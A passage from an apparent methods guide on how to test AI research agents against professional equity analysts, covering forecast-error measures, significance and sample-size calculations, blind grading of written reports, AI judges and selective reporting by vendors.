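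Over the 1,068 forecasts for 2019, Gemini's average absolute error was 7% smaller than the random walk's, and its root mean squared error was 8% smaller. Kuryłek's main measure used the arctangent of each percentage error to limit the effect of companies near break-even, so a miss of 200% counts as 1.11 and a miss of 20,000% as only 1.57. On that measure the random walk had the smaller error, 0.687 against Gemini's 0.725. Chance would rarely produce gaps as large as these, whether they favor Gemini or the random walk.

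Kuryłek explains that the random walk had smaller percentage errors, particularly at companies with very small earnings, while Gemini had smaller errors in monetary terms. An AI vendor and a skeptic could each quote the result that suits them, and both would be describing the same forecasts accurately.

Neither result is strong evidence about Gemini. Kuryłek tried three values of a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary and kept the one with the lowest arctangent error for 2019, the test year, which helped Gemini on the measure it lost. Its wins on the other two measures could come partly from memory, since its training data probably covered 2019 and hiding company names is a weak safeguard. The random walk also led on the arctangent measure in 2017 and 2018, but luck could explain the margins.

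### Target prices and recommendations

Testers usually score target prices in three ways. The hit rate is the share of targets that the stock price reached. Absolute error is the size of the gap between the target and the final price, usually as a percentage. Signed bias is the average gap with its sign kept, so a target 30% too high and another 30% too low give a bias of zero and an average absolute error of 30%.

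Hit rates are the easiest scores to inflate, because an analyst can set a target just above today's price. A $100 share whose price moves at random, with annual volatility of 30%, has about a 97% chance of reaching $101 within a year but only about a 38% chance of reaching $130. In the test by Haque and colleagues, Grok's six-month targets had a higher hit rate than Firm A's (44% against 40%) but a much larger average error (49% against 30%).

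Human analysts have a poor record on target prices. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, studied analysts' 12-month targets from 2000 to 2009. The targets implied returns that were on average 15 percentage points higher than actual returns, and the average absolute error was 45%. Share prices met 38% of the targets at the end of the 12 months and 64% at some point during them.

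Chance alone would produce much of the gap between 38% and 64%. If a share moves at random, its chance of reaching a given higher price at some time in the year is about twice its chance of ending the year above that price. A tester who reports hit rates should therefore compare them with how often a randomly moving share would have hit the same targets.

The 45% error should also be compared with the error of a simple rule. If a share's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 40%, its average move in either direction is about 32%, which is also the average error of forecasting no change. This calculation is only illustrative, but an agent that matches analysts on target prices may have matched people who did worse than a no-change forecast.

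Researchers disagree about whether some analysts are reliably better at target prices. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang found differences that persisted, but too weakly to matter much to an investor. Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker (2012), in *Target Price Accuracy*, found persistent ability across 16 countries. Analysts with a good past record, more experience and a large employer set more accurate targets, as did those who followed more companies. Clement, by contrast, found that analysts who followed more companies were less accurate on earnings. Testers who want strong human opponents on target prices should therefore rank analysts on their past targets, because a ranking based on earnings forecasts may pick the wrong people.

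Recommendations are usually scored by the share's later return minus the market's. Without that subtraction, a rising market makes "buy" ratings look skillful. Suppose an agent rates ten shares "buy" in a year when the market returns 20%, and all ten rise, by 14% on average. Every call was right about direction, but an investor who followed them would have earned 6 percentage points less than an index fund.

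Subtracting the market's return still leaves differences in risk, since volatile shares tend to rise more than the market in good years. Michaely and Womack partly corrected for this by comparing each share with companies of similar size. Another approach is to score only the ranking. For each day, Wang and colleagues ranked companies by each model's scores and by their returns relative to the market, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. The best of the 13 models reached 0.077 for the day the market could first react to a filing. Small positive values are normal for this kind of task.

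The tester also needs a rule for "hold" ratings. If only "buy" and "sell" count, an agent can avoid being wrong by rating every difficult share "hold". The tester can prevent this by comparing the average return of the "buys" with that of all the other shares the agent rated.

### Forecasts that come with probabilities

Equity analysts seldom attach probabilities to their forecasts, but some other professional analysts do so routinely, and AI agents will do so on request. The standard measure for probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better.

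A forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *x*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*x* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *x* equals *q*. Simple accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, lacks this property because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

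Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides one of the best human records. It covers a government intelligence unit whose analysts wrote about foreign affairs for policy makers and gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened. Across 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports, the average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

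The Brier score splits into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts cut 0.182 (76%) from that by separating likely events from unlikely ones, but imperfect calibration added 0.016. Senior analysts separated events better than junior ones.

The calibration error was mostly underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that relabeling the forecasts, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tuned the relabeling on the same forecasts, so it might improve new ones less. As with the bias-corrected consensus, a tester could score an agent against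 both the original and the relabeled probabilities.

The 1,514 forecasts also exclude some that were hard to score. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, often because the analyst had worded the event loosely, and about 16% of all forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. Adding the first group back with partial credit raised the Brier score to 0.090, and adding the second as 50% forecasts raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores, but a tester who let an AI agent drop its vague forecasts while counting the humans' would give the agent a similar advantage.

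When analysts express probabilities only in words such as "likely", other people can convert the words into numbers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, did this for 2,013 further forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts did well because their questions were easy. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes another method, in which readers estimate the probability each forecast's author had in mind. Those readers should not know the outcome.

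Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, a model with no documents scored 0.244 on questions from a forecasting site. Comparing that with the intelligence analysts' 0.074 would not show which was the better forecaster, because the questions differed. The baseline also depends on the questions. If three-quarters of S&P 500 companies beat the consensus, an agent that gives every company a 75% chance of doing so scores about 0.19 with no skill. The agent should have to beat 0.19, not the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

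*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how calibration can mislead too. Suppose 100 cardinals will elect one of their number as pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. Another gives five front-runners, including the eventual winner, 10% each and the rest about 0.5%. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

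### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

After choosing a measure, the tester can compute the average gap between the agent's error and the baseline's, then decide whether the gap is small enough to call a match.

Many studies look for a match using an ordinary significance test, find "no significant difference" and conclude that the two sides are equal. But that result means only that luck could explain the gap between them. When a study covers very few companies, luck could explain almost any gap, so the study is likely to find no significant difference even if one side is better.

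A non-inferiority test assesses whether the agent could plausibly be worse than the baseline by more than the margin. Medical researchers use it to check that a cheaper or safer drug is not much worse than the standard one. It has four steps.

1. For each forecast, subtract the baseline's error from the agent's. A positive number means that the agent did worse.
2. Average these differences.
3. Calculate the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move by luck. If the differences are independent, it is *s* ÷ √*n*, where *s* is their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and *n* is how many there are.
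4. Add 1.645 standard errors to the average. If the agent were truly worse by the whole margin, this upper limit would fall below the margin only one time in twenty. The agent matches the baseline if the limit is below the margin.

Here are three invented tests with a margin of one percentage point, each with a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Forecasts | Agent's average error minus analysts' | Standard error | Ordinary test | Upper limit | Match? |
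|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +5.0 points | 3.0 | No significant difference | +9.9 | Not shown |
| 900 | +0.1 points | 0.4 | No significant difference | +0.8 | Yes |
| 10,000 | +0.4 points | 0.12 | Agent significantly worse | +0.6 | Yes |

The first agent could be almost ten points worse than the analysts, so it would be careless to call it their equal. The third agent is a little worse than the analysts, but by less than the margin, so it counts as a match. None of the three agents has an upper limit below zero, which the tester would need to claim that an agent beats the analysts.

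### Where the margin comes from

The differences between analysts are a sensible guide to the margin. If clients treat two analysts as interchangeable even though one is usually half a point less accurate, they have little reason to reject an agent for a gap of the same size.

The spread in analysts' average errors is partly luck, though. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026), a study mainly of start-up investors, also reports that analysts' earnings forecasting performance is largely consistent with a random benchmark. Other research, including Clement's, finds lasting differences between analysts. Either way, a margin equal to the raw spread would be too generous, because it would treat bad luck as part of the normal range of skill.

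Splitting the record in two separates luck from lasting differences. The tester compares each analyst's errors with those of colleagues covering the same companies, and averages the result separately for odd and even quarters. An analyst's luck in the odd quarters is unrelated to luck in the even ones, so only lasting differences can make the two averages correlate. Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 4 points in each half, and the correlation between the halves is 0.25. The lasting differences then have a variance of 0.25 × 4² = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points.

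Half of that gives a margin of one point. An agent that trails the average analyst by the full margin would be more accurate than about 31% of analysts, compared with 50% for one that equals the average. With a margin of 4 points, the raw spread, an agent could "match" analysts but be more accurate than only 2% of them. Whether 31% is good enough is a matter of judgment, and a skeptic might insist on 40%.

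The margin must also be smaller than the analysts' lead over a simple forecasting rule. If Firm A's average error is 6% and the seasonal random walk's is 6.8%, a margin of one percentage point would count the random walk as matching Firm A. At horizons of two or three years, analysts may have little or no lead, so matching them would show little forecasting skill whatever the margin.

### How many forecasts a match needs

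The number of forecasts follows from the test. Suppose the agent is truly as accurate as the analysts. The average gap will then land above or below zero by luck, and the tester wants the upper limit to stay below the margin *m* at least 80% of the time. Luck keeps the average gap below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. Adding the 1.645 from the test gives

*m* = (1.645 + 0.842) × *s* ÷ √*n*

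and rearranging gives

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × *s* ÷ *m*)²

With the invented values *s* = 12 points and *m* = 1 point, *n* is (2.487 × 12)², or about 890 independent forecasts. Halving the margin would quadruple the number to about 3,560. The same number would be needed if the agent were truly half a point worse than the analysts, because only half the margin would be left to allow for chance. If the agent were truly one point better, about 220 forecasts would be enough.

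Stock picking is noisier. Suppose an agent's recommendations truly beat the market by 3 points a year, an excellent record, and a tester wants to show it. If yearly returns relative to the market have a standard deviation of 35 points, the tester needs about 840 independent recommendations, using the same formula with 3 points in place of the margin.

### Companies that report in the same quarter

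Forecasts for the same quarter are not independent. If new tariffs arrive in March and the agent underestimates their effect, it will be too optimistic about hundreds of companies at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit this. Someone who assumes that one candidate will win an election, and bases every other forecast on that, will score very well if the guess is right. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately arranged his answers to maximize his chance of coming first. An agent can benefit in the same way by chance. If it happens to be pessimistic about every company just before a recession, it will appear very skilled for one quarter.

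Let *c* be the correlation between the differences (the agent's error minus the analysts') for two companies in the same quarter. By the same algebra as for analysts' shared errors, a quarter with *k* companies has an average difference whose variance is *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) ÷ *k*. The tester therefore has to multiply the number of forecasts by

1 + (*k* − 1)*c*

For *k* = 100 and *c* = 0.01, this is 1.99, so the test needs about 1,770 forecasts instead of 890. At 100 forecasts a quarter, that takes 18 quarters, or four and a half years. A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice in any pair of companies, but it doubles the length of the test. The table gives the number of quarters for other cases with the same *s* and *m*.

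| Companies per quarter | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 45 | 79 |
| 100 | 9 | 18 | 53 |
| 400 | 3 | 12 | 47 |

Adding companies helps less and less. With *c* = 0.01, the tester would need nine quarters even with an unlimited number of companies, because averaging across companies in a quarter doesn't remove the error they share.

The tester can estimate *c* from earlier quarters. With 100 differences per quarter and a standard deviation of 12 points, the quarterly averages should have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points if the differences are independent. If it is 1.7 points instead, *c* is about 0.01. The simplest final test averages the differences within each quarter and treats each quarter as one observation. Wang and colleagues similarly counted each date, rather than each filing, as an observation in their ranking of returns. With few observations,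 the multiplier in the upper limit should be larger than 1.645. It is 1.74 for 18 quarters and 2.35 for four.

The proposed test of Agent X, with 200 companies over four quarters, is too small. If *s* is 12 points and *c* is 0.01, its 800 forecasts carry as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.73 points. In the opening section's example, the agent's error was 6.8% and Firm A's was 6%. Even with the smaller multiplier, the upper limit on that 0.8-point gap would be about 2 points, so the agent would not have shown a match. An agent exactly as good as Firm A would fail the test more often than it passed. With 200 companies, the test needs 14 quarters.

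### What four quarters can settle

Few vendors will wait three or four years, and few models stay on sale that long. There are ways to learn something sooner.

The tester can publish the range of plausible gaps instead of a verdict. Four quarters with 100 companies each give a standard error of about 0.85 points. If the measured average gap is zero, the agent could still be up to about 2 points worse than the analysts, which may be all that some customers need to know.

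A short test can also rule out a match. If the agent's average error is 5 points larger than the analysts', four quarters are enough to show that it isn't within one point of theirs. Four quarters may also be enough to show that the agent beats the seasonal random walk, since its lead over that baseline is usually much larger than the gap between two good forecasters. If the agent can't pass this easier test within a year, the longer one is unnecessary.

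Reducing the noise shortens the test the most. If a steadier error measure or an average of several runs of the agent halves *s* relative to the margin, the test needs five quarters instead of 18. The tester has to choose between these methods using earlier data, because trying several measures on the final results and keeping the least noisy would again mean choosing the score after seeing the results.

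For a full-length test, the claim can cover a product rather than one version of a model. Each quarter, the tester runs whatever version the vendor is selling that day, so the result describes what a customer who subscribed throughout would have received. A strong average could hide a poor latest version, so the tester should publish each quarter's gap and the version tested.

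## Grading written research reports

Error measures work on numbers, but most of an analyst's report is argument about why a company will keep its customers, what could go wrong, and how much of this the share price already reflects. Later figures can't show whether an argument was good, so qualified people have to judge it. The tester needs human reports written under known conditions, and graders who don't know who wrote each report. Someone also has to check the facts separately, because a well-written report can impress readers even when its figures are wrong.

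### Recruiting the human writers

A tester can buy published reports or pay analysts to write new ones. Published reports are cheap and show what clients receive, but the tester can't find out how long the analyst took or how much of the text an AI wrote. A tester who pays for new reports can control both.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the difference between people and machines. They offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

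Studies often omit the time limits for their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, mostly for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, but only one gave the time allowed. A human score means something different after ten seconds per question than after ten minutes, and the same is true of a research report written in a day rather than a month.

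*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that would suit an equity test just as well. Testers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method, and every difference between the human and AI tests. Testers without a human baseline should explain why and justify whatever they used instead.

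*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a well-documented example, though from machine-learning research instead of finance. It measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each of the eight tasks. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall. Both sent their instructions to the same AI programmer, which ran the experiments without being told whether a person or a model had designed them.

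Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. They then compared how much computing the experts and Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

The human baseline was the best attempt on each task, while the model's figure averaged several attempts. This favors the humans, just as picking the best analyst after the results are out would, so it makes the model's win more impressive. Although both had equal computing, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The model might have done better with more money. Jaffe and Sherburn list such biases and note whether each may overstate or understate the models' ability, and people testing equity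 research agents could do the same.

In an equity version, each analyst and the agent would cover the same company with the same data subscriptions and deadline. As with published forecasts, the analysts should normally be free to use AI, and the tester should publish what the analysts used and what each report cost.

### Hiding who wrote what

The best-known blind comparison of AI and professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who supplied the tasks averaged 14 years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task came with the document that a professional had produced for it. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and the source files, then ranked the human's work and the AI's without labels showing which was which.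 Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Removing the labels did not fully hide who wrote each report. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognizes an AI report may score it lower because they dislike AI or higher because they admire it. Patwardhan and colleagues left the style unchanged because they wanted to grade the work as the models produced it.

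Layout can also affect the grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 46% on PDFs. Some of that gap must come from the tasks, because different occupations use different formats. But when OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting errors, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

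Clients value good layout, but a tester who wants to compare only the analysis should have someone outside the grading team copy every report into one template, with the same fonts, chart style and maximum length. That person should delete firm names, analysts' names and legal notices, but leave the wording of the argument unchanged. An AI shouldn't do this job, because it might improve the weaker report without anyone noticing. Graders should see the two reports in random order.

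After grading, each expert should guess which report the AI wrote. If about half the guesses are right, the blinding worked. If 80% are right, the tester should publish the grades separately for the experts who guessed correctly and those who didn't.

中财网's *AI智能体全自动写研报 质量已媲美真人* (2026) describes a Chinese broker's system that uses the model DeepSeek V4 Pro as news collector, data engineer, writer and editor. In July 2026, the broker claimed that the system's reports were very close to human work in structure, reasoning and style, and hard to tell apart from it in a blind test. The blind-test claim is about whether readers can guess who wrote a report, but the publicity treats it as a measure of quality, with a headline announcing that AI agents write research reports automatically and already rival humans in quality.

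The article does not name the broker or give the number of readers, reports or correct guesses. Even with those details, readers' guesses about which report came from the AI would not measure quality. Suppose two reports on gold have the same structure and tone, but one relies on an interest rate that is six months out of date. Readers who don't check the rate can't tell which report came from the AI, even though one of them is wrong. A GDPval grader could also recognize Claude by its first-person phrasing and still prefer its work.

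The broker's example was also a monthly review of a gold fund, which needs no company accounts, earnings forecast or share recommendation. If readers really can't identify the AI's reports, their opinions of AI can't distort the grades, so the reports would suit a blind comparison of quality, which the broker would still have to run.

### How often experts agree

Two experts who read the same pair of reports often prefer different ones. In GDPval, graders agreed 71% of the time, counting cases where only one of them called a tie as half an agreement. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing entries, 23% of the new ratings put the AI's work ahead of the human's.

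A simple model can estimate how often a grader is right from the 71% agreement rate. Suppose one report in each pair is truly better, and each grader, without ties, picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this to 0.71 gives *p* ≈ 0.82. The majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to use three.

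Grading errors make the weaker side look better than it is. If an agent's report is better than the professional's for only 20% of companies, graders who are right 82% of the time will prefer it in 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 31% of comparisons. Graders who choose at random will prefer it in half, which makes the agent look equal to the professionals. Anyone claiming that the two are equal therefore has to show that the graders can tell good reports from bad. One way is to include a few pairs made of a sound professional report and a copy with planted errors, such as a division's revenue counted twice. If the graders often prefer the faulty copy, their other grades are weak evidence.

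Agreement among financial analysts can be lower than in GDPval. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts compared an expert-written grading rubric with an AI-generated one for each of 45 finance questions, without knowing which was which. One pair of analysts agreed on 36 questions, the other two pairs agreed on 28 and 26, and all three analysts agreed on 23. Full reports may be even harder to judge than rubrics.

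The percentage of agreement can also mislead when one side wins most of the time, because two graders who usually prefer the same side will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 80% of pairs. If each prefers the analyst's report half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each prefers the analyst's report 85% of the time, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, and kappa is about 0.22. The graders in the second case may be just as careful, but their kappa is lower because they would agree more often by chance. The tester should publish the raw counts with kappa so that readers can see which case applies.

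### GDPval's scores for financial analysts

In the original GDPval results, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and calls it a win rate. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard has one figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, so anyone comparing two scores has to check that both count ties.

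These scores cover all 44 occupations. One is OpenAI's "financial and investment analysts" category, which is broader than equity analysts. The paper shows results for each occupation only in a chart. In some occupations, every model's win rate is low, while in others several models are near parity.

The open part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at each task, so a model receives 45 grades for financial analysts' work, but they cover only five tasks. If a model's win rate typically varies by 35 percentage points from task to task, the average over five tasks has a standard error of about 16 points. A score of 50% would then be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. GPT-5.2's overall score of 70.9% therefore doesn't establish that it beats financial analysts, and a tester would need far more than five finance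 tasks to find out.

Newer scores often leave out human work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation, GDPval-AA. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2. Elo ratings come from head-to-head results, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means Astra's work would beat Sol's about 44% of the time. Nobody can convert that gap into a win rate against financial analysts unless the comparison includes human work.

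### AI as the grader

Expert grading is slow. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to review a task for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86, and Haque and colleagues found that grading a full equity report took each expert tens of hours. Many testers therefore use a language model as the judge.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. It did worse on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own writing. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts as the main method.

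*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) tested three smaller judges on GDPval tasks. Pairs of judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With only 32 comparisons, its true agreement rate could plausibly be between 55% and 84%. The judges' agreement with one another is limited evidence that they grade accurately, because they may share the same mistakes, as analysts do.

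Testers often instruct AI judges to grade fairly. *WorkFactory* (2026), for example, tells its judge not to infer which model wrote a submission from style or filenames, or to favor a submission because of its position. Such instructions are easy to add, but removing the clues is safer. The tester should also avoid a judge made by any company whose agent is in the test, and check the judge's grades against experts' grades on both human and AI reports.

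### The JPMorganChase comparison

Haque and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of AI and professional equity reports described so far in this field, and they relied on an AI judge. They collected 100 professional reports from two institutions, Firm A and Firm B, on 25 S&P 500 companies in technology, finance and health care, all written before the companies' results for two quarters of fiscal 2025. Research agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI then wrote a matching report for each. The agents' instructions included templates that OpenAI's o3 model had extracted from each firm's reports.

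GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four qualities. Google's Gemini was the best agent overall on both templates.

| Quality | Firm A's analysts | Gemini, Firm A's template | Firm B's analysts | Gemini, Firm B's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 2.73 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Assumptions | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Coherence | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
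| Analytical depth | 3.73 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| **Overall** | **2.84** | **2.31** | **1.96** | **1.78** |

Each firm's analysts scored higher than the agents that used that firm's template. But with Firm A's template, all four agents scored between 2.02 and 2.31, higher than the 1.96 scored by Firm B's analysts. Whether the agents fell short of professionals therefore depends on which firm's analysts they are compared with.

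The rubric probably explains part of this. The judge's instructions list the sections a complete report should have, including "Analyst Note", "Bulls / Bears", "Economic Moat" and "Capital Allocation". These closely follow the headings in Firm A's template, so a Firm B report could lose marks for following its own format. The agents also had Firm A's template, so the headings don't explain why Firm A beat them. But an agent that organized its argument in a different and better way would have lost marks too.

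The evidence that GPT-5 is a reliable judge is also weaker than its 80% agreement with experts makes it seem. Eight experts graded AI reports on eight companies, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 80% of report pairs, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. Choosing the best of three judges on a small sample tends to overstate how well that judge agrees with experts. More importantly, the sample contained no professional reports. The main result compares GPT-5's grades for analysts with its grades for agents, but the researchers validated only its grades for agents.

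The judge's instructions for coherence also include hints added "so the weak example scores Poor/Fair". Tuning a judge on examples is reasonable, but the examples should come from outside the test. Otherwise, the designers may build their own expectations into the grades.

Firm A's grades may be based on fewer reports than the collection suggests. The average of 50 whole-number grades is always a multiple of 0.02, but two of Firm A's grades, 2.73 and 1.91, are not. The smallest number of reports that fits all four of its grades is 11, though 44 would also fit.

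Some of the agents' faults can be identified without a judge. One report assumed that revenue would grow 8% a year, while its own table implied almost 10%. For Apple, a professional projected iPhone unit sales, while an agent projected only company-wide totals. Another professional valued a company at $175 a share in a bad scenario and $266 in a good one, while the agent's report on the same company gave a single target of $210.

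### Forecasts and share prices in the same test

Across six financial measures, Firm A's average forecast error (SMAPE) was 17.14%, and the agents' ranged from 17.49% for xAI's Grok to 27.56% for Perplexity. Firm A's lead over Grok depends on the averaging method. If each measure counts equally, Grok's average error is 17.1% and Firm A's is 18.3%, mostly because Firm A's error on free cash flow was 52%. Without that measure, Firm A's average is 11.5% and Grok's is 18.1%. A single overall figure hides that Firm A was clearly better at forecasting the income statement.

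The two firms also differed from each other, with errors on earnings per share of 3.7% for Firm B and 27.6% for Firm A on the same companies and quarters. Skill alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap, and the firms may have been forecasting different periods or using different accounting bases. The agents using Firm B's template had errors of 10% to 35%, but three of the four were more accurate than Firm B on revenue.

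After six months, 53.3% of Firm A's buy and sell calls had been right about the direction of the share price, compared with 61.8% to 76.9% for the agents and 83.3% for Firm B. Three of the four agents also set more accurate six-month target prices than Firm A, but Firm B's were the most accurate.

The agents' wins over Firm A are open to doubt because the researchers generated the AI reports after the firm's, sometimes when the company being analyzed had already announced its results. Search could have returned this later information despite the date limit in the prompt. Nearly all citations respected the limit, but an agent can read a later page without citing it.

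The samples were also small, because each firm supplied at most 50 reports and "hold" ratings did not count. The measure ignores the market's overall movement, so it can reward an agent that rates nearly everything a "buy". GPT-4o with ordinary web search, whose reports averaged only 1.50 for quality, got 84.2% of its six-month calls right, more than Firm A or any research agent. The paper also gives two figures for the OpenAI agent's six-month accuracy on Firm A's template, 76.9% and 66.7%, and the difference between them is larger than some of the gaps between agents and analysts.

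The agents' models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also out of date, so a tester would have to rerun the comparison to learn whether agents or analysts write better reports now.

### Checking claims against sources

Haque and colleagues also used language models to extract factual claims from each AI report and check them against the sources it cited. With Firm A's template, the cited source supported 86.0% of the OpenAI agent's claims, 75.6% of Perplexity's, 69.6% of Gemini's and 53.2% of Grok's. Gemini had the highest quality grade but ranked third on support, so the tester should check facts separately from grading.

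An unsupported claim can still be true. One report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion, but linked to a page that had never existed. Another gave the wrong date for the end of a UK investigation into Amazon, even though the page it cited had the right one. An investor would care much more about the second mistake.

Professional reports rarely include citations, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence instead. It found support for 75.9% of Firm A's claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors, some of which came from rounding or conflicting sources. The OpenAI agent's 86.0% does not show that it was more accurate than Firm A, because its claims had to match a source it had chosen, while some of the analysts' claims may have come from paid data or conversations that a web search can't find.

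A fairer check treats both sides' claims alike:

1. **Draw the same number of claims from every report**, and remove the citations and anything that identifies the author.
2. **Mix the claims together** and give them to checkers who have company filings and the same paid databases.
3. **Sort each claim** as true, false or impossible to verify.
4. **Record how much each false claim matters.** A wrong debt figure can change a valuation, while a wrong founding date can't.
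5. **Check the AI's citations as a separate score**, since a reader who can't trace a claim has to do the research again.

### What a blind test of reports would cost

The sample-size formula for forecasts also works for blind preferences. Suppose the agent and the analysts write equally good reports, and the tester wants to show that experts prefer the agent's at least 40% of the time, a margin of 10 percentage points below an even split. Three graders decide one verdict per company by majority vote, and the verdicts have a standard deviation of about 50 points. If the verdicts are independent, the tester needs (2.487 × 50 ÷ 10)², or about 155 companies.

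That means 465 gradings. At GDPval's 109 minutes and $86 each, they would take about 845 hours and cost about $40,000, excluding any new human reports. If each grading took 20 hours, as Haque and colleagues' experience suggests it might, the total would be 9,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

As with forecasts, researchers running a smaller test can report a range instead of a verdict. If the agent and the analysts each win on half of 40 companies, the agent's true win rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, so the test can't show that the agent matches the analysts to within 10 points.

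## Who runs the test and what gets published

Many tests of AI research agents come from the companies that sell the agents. A vendor can follow good rules on sampling, baselines and scoring and still inflate its claims by choosing which results to publish.

### How choosing a result turns luck into skill

Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions of its agent, with different prompts or underlying models, and counts how often each version's EPS forecast is closer to actual earnings than the consensus on 50 companies. Suppose also that every version is exactly as accurate as the consensus, so each has an even chance of winning on any company. Each version then wins on 25 companies on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 companies.

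If *P* is the chance that one version reaches a given score, the chance that at least one of 20 reaches it is 1 − (1 − *P*)²⁰.

| Companies won, out of 50 | Chance that one version does this well | Chance that the best of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or more | 24% | over 99% |
| 30 or more | 10% | 88% |
| 32 or more | 3% | 48% |
| 34 or more | 0.8% | 14% |

If a vendor tests 20 versions of its agent on 50 companies, and each version independently has a 50% chance of beating Wall Street analysts on each company, the best version will win on an average of 31.6 companies, or 63%. The vendor could truthfully announce that result, but the same version would win on about half of 50 new companies.

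The calculation assumes that the versions' results are independent. Versions of one agent tested on the same companies will often win and lose together, so picking the best one inflates the score less. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best would average about 59%. Larger tests also reduce this inflation. With 500 companies, the best of 20 independent versions would average 54%.

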